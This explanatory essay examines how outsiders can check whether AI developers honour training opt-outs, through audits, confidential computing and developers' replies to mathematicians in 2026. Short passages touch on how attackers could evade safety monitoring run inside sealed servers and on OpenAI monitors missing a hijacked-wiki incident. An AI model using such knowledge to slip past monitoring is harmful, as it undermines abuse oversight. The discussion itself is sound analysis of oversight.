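| 300,000 | 0.001% | 500 |

An independent audit can find no failures even though up to 50,000 people may have lost their opt-out. The audit report should state that possible number, since the developer's press office will certainly publicize the finding of no failures.

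The calculation holds only if the auditor would notice every failure. Suppose the developer trains on one eligible chat in 100, and the auditor sends one chat from each account and looks only in the finished training sets. An account with a lost opt-out would then show up one time in 100. A clean result from 3,000 accounts would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, or five million people. The auditor therefore needs the list of eligible chats before the developer selects from it.

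The auditor should also open a few hundred accounts and leave training on. If their chats are missing from the list, the list is incomplete, and the clean result for the other accounts is not evidence that their chats were kept out of training.

Another weakness of new accounts is that they have never lapsed, changed plan or gone through a migration like ChatGPT's in 2024. An auditor can also draw real accounts at random, but might still miss a fault that affects a small group. If 1% of opted-out users had let a subscription lapse and resubscribed, and 5% of those had lost their choice, 25,000 people would be affected. A random sample of 3,000 accounts would include about 30 resubscribers, with a 21% chance that none of them showed the fault. An auditor who tested 300 resubscribers instead would almost certainly find it.

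### The case against audits

Most of the cost of an audit is people's time, since a program can compare millions of records overnight. A company with a billion users can afford this, but a small developer might do better to add the training control to a SOC 2 report it already pays for.

Developers also worry about secrecy, because an auditor could learn how they choose training data, and users might not want another stranger reading their chats. The privacy concern is easy to address, because an auditor checking opt-outs mostly needs an account code, a time and a setting, and can search for its own test chats without opening anyone else's. Confidentiality agreements can protect the selection methods, provided they do not also cover the audit's results.

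A more serious problem is that companies pay the auditors who check them. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that data about its users had reached Cambridge Analytica.

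Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Anthropic's own requirements say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but they don't address friendships.

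Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator or consumer body choose the auditor.

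Readers may also misunderstand what an auditor has checked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. This has already happened with privacy seals, badges showing that a third party has approved a website's privacy practices. *Your Privacy Is Sealed* (Rifon, LaRose and Choi, 2005) found in an experiment that a seal increased people's trust in a website. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

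Assurance can therefore raise trust whether or not a company deserves it. It is harder to know whether a detailed, critical audit would raise trust in an AI developer, because no large developer has published one on opt-outs. The better argument for audits is that they change what companies do. The factories in Gujarat cut their emissions, and OpenRouter removed three providers within days of reading Dragos's findings.

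### Systems that the developer cannot read

An auditor checks whether a developer has misused data it can read. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the developer from reading the data at all.

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server and on the disk, but the prompt sits in the server's memory as plain text while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI servers, points out that a developer that controls both the hardware and the software can read everything in that memory. If the developer rents its servers, the cloud company may be able to read it too.

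Confidential computing uses processors that encrypt part of the memory and keep the rest of the machine out, including its operator. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Attestation lets a user's device check what is running inside it before sending anything. Details vary, but a session goes roughly like this:

1. The server starts its software inside the protected area. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would change if anybody altered the program.
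2. The user's device and the protected area each create new keys for this session and use them to agree on a shared secret. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford group that built a working prototype, puts this step before attestation.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint, together with the server's session key, using a secret that the chip manufacturer built into it.
4. The device, or an independent service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If they do not match, the device sends nothing.
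5. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can read it. The model answers, the server encrypts the reply, and the software deletes the prompt.

The signature has to cover the session key as well as the fingerprint. Otherwise a dishonest server could pass on evidence from a genuine machine and read the messages itself. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere uses an Intel service to check the link between the key and the fingerprint.

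Attestation proves which program a server is running, but a program that saved every prompt would also pass if it were on the approved list, so somebody has to read the program. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled iPhone requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records each version in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers running a version in the log. An outside company relays the request so that Apple does not see the phone's internet address, and the servers have no tool that would let an engineer log in.

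Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones, using its own AI chips in sealed areas of its data centres. NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to examine the system, found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of messages through the relay. Google considered this a low risk. Ordinary Gemini chats, which human reviewers may read, do not have Private AI Compute's protection. Businesses can build their own version with Google Cloud software that opens an attested connection and then sends prompts that only the verified server can decrypt.

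Anthropic has published research on confidential inference but offers users no such service. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. The accompanying paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), covers design principles and security risks. The work is meant to protect users' data and to prevent theft of the model, and the second purpose gives Anthropic a commercial reason to finish it. In October 2026 the company took on the technology and staff of Opaque, a confidential computing firm, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong forum post, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

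### What attestation leaves open

Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges the remaining risks. Attackers may deduce secrets by measuring a chip's timing or other side effects, or by probing the hardware. An observer can see when someone sends a message, how long it is and which model they use. The operator can also switch the machine off.

Physical attacks matter more here than in most security problems because the developer or its cloud supplier owns the building. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. Someone with those keys could forge the evidence in step 3. The attack requires opening the server, which a determined company could do but an employee working remotely could not.

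Attestation also requires users to trust the chip manufacturer. Mathematical proofs could show which model produced an answer without relying on any manufacturer, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. For a service with hundreds of millions of daily users, attestation is the only practical choice for now.

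The harder conflict is with abuse monitoring, because a developer that cannot read prompts cannot see 300 slightly different attempts at the same forbidden request. Anthropic adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without watching for unusual activity. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards addresses this by keeping the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, which ordinary chatbot users do not have.

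The developer could instead run the monitoring software inside the protected area, where it would examine each chat and send out only a warning. To catch repeated attempts, the software would need to store something between chats, such as an encrypted count of each account's refused requests. Users could not know what leaves with the warning unless researchers inspected the software, but publishing it would help attackers evade it. The developer could show it to a few auditors in confidence and publish only its fingerprint, but users would then have to trust the auditors, and attestation is meant to replace trust in people.

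### Christakis's sealed mode

The law professor whose comparison of five chatbots appeared earlier does not ask developers to protect every chat in this way. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects on which people predictably reveal a great deal, starting with health and wellbeing. It would have six default protections:

- The developer would not train on the chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it defines in advance.
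- Anything the chatbot remembers would stay within the mode, and the user could view and delete it.
- The mode would show no advertisements, and the developer would not use the chats to choose advertisements elsewhere.
- The developer would delete chats quickly.
- Staff would read a chat only in exceptional cases, under set criteria that an auditor can check.
- The developer would keep unalterable logs of staff access and have outsiders review them periodically.

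Temporary chats differ from the sealed mode because they mainly limit what is saved in the user's own history. In the sealed mode, a person with a long illness could return to the same conversation for months without the developer's staff or systems accessing it.

There is some evidence that people want stronger protections. Christakis cites a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. In another survey, 62% of people who use generative AI were willing to discuss medical matters with a chatbot. Many people will evidently share this information anyway, so warning them not to is weak protection.

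One objection to sealed mode is that it could become another promise users can't check. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, already keeps health chats separate and out of training, but users have only the company's word for it. Christakis accepts that sealed mode needs independent verification to be more than a marketing label. He lists possible forms of oversight, from companies' own declarations to certificates and official seals from data protection authorities, but doesn't choose between them. Given what happened with TRUSTe, a declaration or a paid certificate would not be enough. Confidential computing would help most, and he cites Apple's servers and Meta's similar system for WhatsApp to show that it is feasible.

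It is also unclear who decides whether a chat is sensitive. If users have to choose the mode, most will forget, and someone who uploads a hospital letter to an ordinary chat gets no protection. If software chooses, it has to read the chat first, and it will miss some sensitive chats. A developer could reduce the problem by letting users seal an existing chat, but that would not undo anything already done with it.

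Safety exceptions will be difficult too. A user who mentions suicide may need help that depends on somebody noticing, and someone planning a poisoning could present the question as a medical one. The mode protects little if the exceptions are broad, but if they are narrow, the developer will sometimes miss a person it could have helped. Monitoring inside the protected area would deal with some of these cases by warning the user and offering help before any human sees the chat.

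Offering a sealed mode would probably make a developer's other chats look unsafe, just as formal privacy notices made some customers suspicious, and a developer may fear this. But staff and contractors can read some of those other chats, so users would be right to be more careful with them.

### How an outsider can tell

A customer can ask for the full SOC 2 report and check its type, the months it covers, whether it includes privacy, and whether any control mentions model training. The scope of an ISO certificate matters most, because it may cover only one product or office. A certificate that does not cover the systems that select training data is no evidence of whether the developer honors opt-outs.

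Readers of an audit can find out who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor asked to see, and what the developer refused to share. They also need to know how many accounts the auditor tested, because without that number they can't work out how many failures there could be despite a clean result.

Attestation is easier to test because researchers can do so on their own computers. They can check whether the developer has published the server software, build it themselves and compare fingerprints. They can also set the user's software to expect a different fingerprint and see whether it refuses to connect. People without technical skills can ask the company's support staff to look at something in one of their chats. If the staff can open the chat, the developer can read it, even if the product's name suggests otherwise.

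## Answering a user who asks whether their work was used

Few users can commission an audit or send their questions to a sealed server. Someone who suspects that an AI developer has used their work can usually only ask, then decide whether to believe the reply. In 2026 two mathematicians asked OpenAI, and neither got a conclusive answer.

### Buckmaster's drafts

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, spent most of a year studying whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. They worked privately, independently of their employers, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August 2026 they proved that a fluid can reach unlimited speed in this way under the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction,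 if a smooth outside force acts on it.

The Navier–Stokes equations include the friction. Whether they can break down in the same way was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of these problems. It then set the model to work on all the open ones. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down too, again under a smooth outside force.

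By then Buckmaster had heard rumours about his own work, and he had written to OpenAI on 3 September. When he spoke to its researchers on 6 September, he asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. They replied that the model had not gone through users' data. When he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer", according to his public statement the next day, which Willison quotes. The two sides also quarrelled over authorship and still disagree about what they said. Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used the pair's data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

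In the 8 September post that published its proof, OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". OpenAI considered it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

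### Thom's one-line reply

Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had asked OpenAI a similar question a month earlier. At the start of August the company announced that its model had settled ten open problems. One was whether every group, an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, is "sofic", meaning that shufflings of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. The model found a group that is not sofic.

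A key step in the proof used a theorem that Thom and Gábor Kun had published in 2019. Most specialists had expected the answer to come from a different direction, and Thom had discussed his own techniques at length with ChatGPT in the preceding months. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) describes emailing two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to complain that the announcement ignored earlier work. OpenAI changed the announcement. Thom also asked whether his conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Sellke's full answer on this point was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

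Thom let the matter rest until he read OpenAI's answer to Buckmaster, which treated access and training separately. He could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only access, and he now calls Sellke's reply "materially misleading", whatever Sellke intended. He does not claim that OpenAI used his conversations. He writes that his techniques were public, so the model's use of them is not evidence that it learned them from those conversations. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), OpenAI had not publicly responded to Thom by 10 September.

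Thom had turned training off on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. He points out that this does not cover his earlier conversations.

Sellke may have had good grounds for his reply. If the model's training data ended before Thom's conversations began, it could not have included them, and Sellke could have said so in one more sentence. If he had no such date, it is hard to see how he could have known in August whether Thom's conversations were used, since OpenAI said in September that it could not establish this for another user.

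### What the answers covered

The distinction between storing a conversation, looking at it and training on it shows where the gaps are.

| Question | Answer to Buckmaster and Alpöge | Answer to Thom |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI still store the conversations? | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Did a person or an agent look at them? | No, for its researchers and agents | No |
| Did a model train on them? | Unlikely, but OpenAI cannot rule it out | Unclear whether the denial covers this |

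OpenAI's denial of access is fairly strong. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on heightened-security computers without live web access. But Brown also said that the company's monitors used to run only on released products, not during internal evaluations, and that none of its monitoring systems had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. An outsider therefore has to trust logs that OpenAI has not published. The denial also doesn't mention contractors who rate chats or staff who investigate abuse. Neither group is likely to have passed on a proof in fluid dynamics, but a user who asks "did anyone look?" is asking about them too.

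The answer about training is much weaker. OpenAI gave no reason for "unlikely" and did not describe the "derived" data, which could include rated conversations, scores for a reward model, or exercises built from a coding session. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, was more direct about the general practice. Wu reports that he said OpenAI uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every other developer of language models does the same.

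Buckmaster could not learn from any of this whether his account had been eligible for training. OpenAI could have found out by checking the account's settings, without opening any drafts.

### Why removing the name also removes the answer

De-identification protects users because a contractor who reads a chat, a thief who steals it or a court that orders its release will not see an account name beside it.

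Removing the account link also removes the easiest way to answer the question. To list every conversation of Buckmaster's in a training set, OpenAI would need a record connecting his account to those conversations. If it has kept one, the conversations are less anonymous than it claims, but without one even an honest employee could not produce the list. European law does not require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests later.

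When a developer has removed the link between text and user accounts to protect privacy, "we cannot rule it out" may be an accurate reply. But the text remains, and the developer can still search it. A user who wants an answer can supply the passages and permit the search, which addresses the objection that searching would invade their privacy.

Breunig (2023) offers a limited precedent in *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*, which describes a request he made under California's privacy law. OpenAI's support team replied in April 2023 that it had searched its training data for his verified personal data, such as his email address, and found no matches. He was sceptical of parts of the reply, and an email address is far easier to search for than an argument about fluids, but the company was then willing to say that it had searched.

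### What a developer can find out

**Cut-off dates.** The easiest evidence to provide is the date of the newest user conversation in the model's training data. Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough on 15 August, 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model. If the newest conversation dated from July, the model could not have learned the breakthrough from Codex, though it could have learned from the pair's earlier drafts. OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so the date has to take that version's training data into account. It should also take into account the training data of any older models whose output the new one learned from. Publishing these dates would reveal nothing about any user.

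A developer can keep a record of what it trained on without keeping users' names. Before it removes the account link, it computes a short code from the text of each message and stores the codes with the name of the training set. Any change to the text would change the code. When a user asks whether a message was used, they send in their own copy, and the developer computes its code and looks for a match. The developer should accept only long passages, because a stranger could use the same check to test guesses at short messages. European regulators might still treat the codes as personal data, which the developer would have to protect and eventually delete. The codes also have to exist before anybody asks, so they would not have helped Buckmaster unless OpenAI already kept something like them.

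If a developer has no record of whether it used someone's work, it can search its training data for passages that the user supplies. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it looked for shared runs of 13 words to find test questions that had ended up in the training data. The same method would find a pasted paragraph, but it would miss a proof rewritten in different notation or a conversation that the developer had used only to score replies.

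The significance of a match depends on whether the text was public. A sentence from Thom's 2019 paper would be in the training data because the paper is public. Buckmaster's drafts were unpublished until 7 September, so a long match in data that OpenAI had collected before then would be strong evidence that the text came from Codex or from somebody who had seen the drafts.

**Planted markers.** Users who want to be able to check later whether a model was trained on their drafts can put a random string in them, then ask the model to complete it. *BIG-bench*, a collection of test questions for language models, includes such a string so that developers can filter the questions out of their training data. If the model has to supply 12 random digits, it has one chance in a trillion of guessing them, so a correct completion would be close to proof. However, models rarely memorise something they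 have seen only once. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in books and trained a small model on them. Existing tests failed to detect sentences of moderate length even after 100 repetitions, and detected only longer passages repeated many times.

**Tests for membership.** Researchers also use membership inference, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen it. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, because loss can also be low on text the model never saw. For example, a model may predict a standard theorem well in an unseen draft because many published papers contain that theorem.

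Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data perform poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a method that takes more computation, comparing the model with many others trained on different data. In practical settings, it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

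Suppose a test gives the right answer 65% of the time, whether or not the text was in the training data, and that someone puts the chance of inclusion at 10% beforehand. After a positive result, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.65) / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.35) ≈ 17%.

A test on a single draft gives too little evidence to accuse or clear anyone. A user with hundreds of drafts could pool the results, but the tester would also need similar drafts that the model definitely never saw. Only OpenAI could have run such a test on the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

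Even if a developer confirms that a user's conversation was in the training data, it still won't know whether the conversation improved the model. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the conversation and compare the two versions, which no developer will do for one user at today's costs. A reply should therefore separate whether the text was in the training data from whether it made a difference. A developer can sometimes establish the first, but almost never the second.

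### Which arguments hold up

OpenAI's defenders often reply that the mathematicians should have opted out. This is partly right for Thom, who left training on until 29 June. No outsider knows whether it is right for Buckmaster and Alpöge. The Next Web lists the products and plans they used, and whether that data was eligible for training, among the facts that would settle the matter. Buckmaster paid from his research funds, but he could have done so with either a personal or a business account, and the two have opposite training defaults. If training was on, then training on the drafts was not misuse. But the opt-out argument does not settle whether the drafts reached a model, or whether OpenAI owed anyone credit.

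Thom argues that it would be ethically indefensible for a company to improve a model with users' unpublished research and then race them to publication without their informed consent, disclosure or credit. His objection holds even if the company's terms permitted the training. He also notes that removing a name does not remove the mathematical idea. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a conflict of interest in which the same company can sell the tool researchers use to develop their ideas, train on permitted conversations, and then deploy the resulting models as researchers.

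Another defence is that thousands of people have asked ChatGPT about every famous problem, so no single user's chats can have mattered much. Most of those chats probably contain the problem statement and some hopeful guesses, and there cannot be many like a year of drafts from two specialists. The number of users does make it harder to attribute anything to one of them, but it also makes it more likely that some user's work contributed, which counts against the defence.

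The claim that the model could have found the proof without anybody's drafts has much better support. Alongside the Navier–Stokes work, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents settled the Euler question for the case with no outside force, a result that Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that a month later OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Users' private drafts can hardly account for all of those.

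The similarity between the two routes is weaker evidence than it first seems. Buckmaster saw the outside force as a red flag because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. But the official statement of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. The forcing approach was also public. Scientific American credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster says his project started from their work.

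The rumour explains the timing better than the drafts do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company tried the prize problems because of talk that Anthropic's models had solved one. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw is now enough for someone to run AI agents until they find it. Knowing that a solution exists makes an expensive search worthwhile. Executives put the cost of OpenAI's search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

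This evidence makes it likely that OpenAI did not need the drafts, but it does not establish that no model trained on them, which was Buckmaster's question. Outsiders still cannot confirm OpenAI's denial. They cannot confirm an accusation either, so their inability to check helps OpenAI as much as it hurts it. But OpenAI could have published the account settings, the cut-off date and the result of a text search, and as of 8 September it had published none of them.

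### What OpenAI and mathematicians did next

Mathematicians had already begun to organise in June 2026, when a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the use of AI in mathematical research. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. On 11 September, Tao (2026) announced a second declaration, by 25 Fields medallists including himself. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the medallists' declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics.

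According to Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, the medallists' main complaint is that AI companies often announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas and cite earlier work. They say this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. Сизов also reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology on 10 September, after researchers there criticised the company. He warns that if a laboratory can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake whoever found a promising route, researchers will stop talking about their work. Live Science's *Predatory behavior* reports that a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prizewinners and young researchers, took up the same worries on 15 September.

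Mathematicians whom OpenAI brought in as advisers described the release of the 722 papers on 7 October as "the beginning, not the completion". On 26 October the company published a post titled *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. OpenAI published that proof eight days after its models found it, compared with three days for Navier–Stokes.

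A slower announcement leaves more time to cite earlier work, but citations cannot show whether a model was trained on someone's unpublished drafts. More researchers will want to know this. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, who will presumably share their unfinished ideas with ChatGPT.

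### A model answer

The developer should reply within two working days, before it knows anything, and should not try to reassure:

> We have received your question but have not checked yet. By [date] we will tell you what we still store, who has opened it, and whether we could have trained on it. This message is not a yes or a no.

European law normally allows a company one month to answer a request about personal data, which is a reasonable limit here too. The full answer could look like this, with the developer's own findings in the brackets:

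> You asked on [date] whether we used your coding sessions to produce our proof. This is what we know as of [date]. We still store [number] of your sessions, which you can download or delete. We checked the access log for your account from [date] to [date], which covers staff, contractors and our AI agents. [Nobody opened your sessions.] Your training setting was on until [date], so we were allowed to train on what you sent before then. The newest user conversation used to train the model that found the proof, or any model it learned from, dates from [date]. You had sent us [number] sessions by that day. With your permission, we searched the training data for the passages you chose and found [no matches of 13 words or more]. This search would miss a reworded passage. We removed the account links from older conversations, so we cannot list all of yours. We also cannot measure how much any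 one conversation changed the model. We are still searching [the data for older models] and will write to you by [date], whatever we find. [Name] is responsible for this answer.

Each sentence in this reply describes one thing the developer did or could not do, so a user can dispute each one separately. Thom could dispute only whether Sellke's sentence was honest.

The paragraph about the training setting discloses only that the company did what its terms allow, though the company's lawyers will worry that it is an admission. People judge an evasive reply harshly even when it hides something harmless. An outright denial that later proved false would do far more damage.

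Cost is a better objection, though the developer can limit it. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked in a year, the company would have 12,000 requests to answer. Software can write the paragraphs about storage, access, settings and dates for everyone, as it does bank statements. Only the text search needs staff, and the developer can reserve it for people with a specific reason, such as an announced result close to their unpublished work.

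If the search finds the user's drafts, the developer should tell the user before it publishes, and cite the drafts if the user agrees. It makes sense to search before announcing a result in any field where the company knows that specialists use its products. OpenAI says it contacted the pair only after its proof was complete. It published two days later, which left enough time to check an account's settings, though perhaps not to search a training set.

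An answer also needs a date, because it may change. Popular AI attributes the sentence about de-identified data to OpenAI's "initial account", and Thom links to an archived copy of the post rather than the live page. If a developer learns more, it should add the new finding below the old one and leave the original wording visible.

### How an outsider can tell

A reader can check which of the questions about storage, access and training any such answer leaves unanswered, and whether qualifying phrases narrow what it says. For example, "in order to solve this problem" limits a denial to one purpose, and "specific user data" may leave out data without a name attached. If the developer calls something unlikely, the reader should look for the reason.

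Users can make their case easier to check by exporting their conversations every month, keeping dated copies of their drafts, and taking a screenshot of the training setting when they start a project. If they give a dated copy to a colleague or a library, they can later show that a passage existed before the developer collected its data. They can also put a random string in each draft, which takes almost no effort and will occasionally provide strong evidence that the draft was used.

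A journalist or consumer group can test how a developer answers this question by opening two accounts, turning training off in one on the first day and leaving it on in the other. After using both for a few months, they ask the developer from each account whether its content was used for training. The replies should differ because only one account was eligible. If both accounts get the same reassurance, the developer probably didn't check either one.
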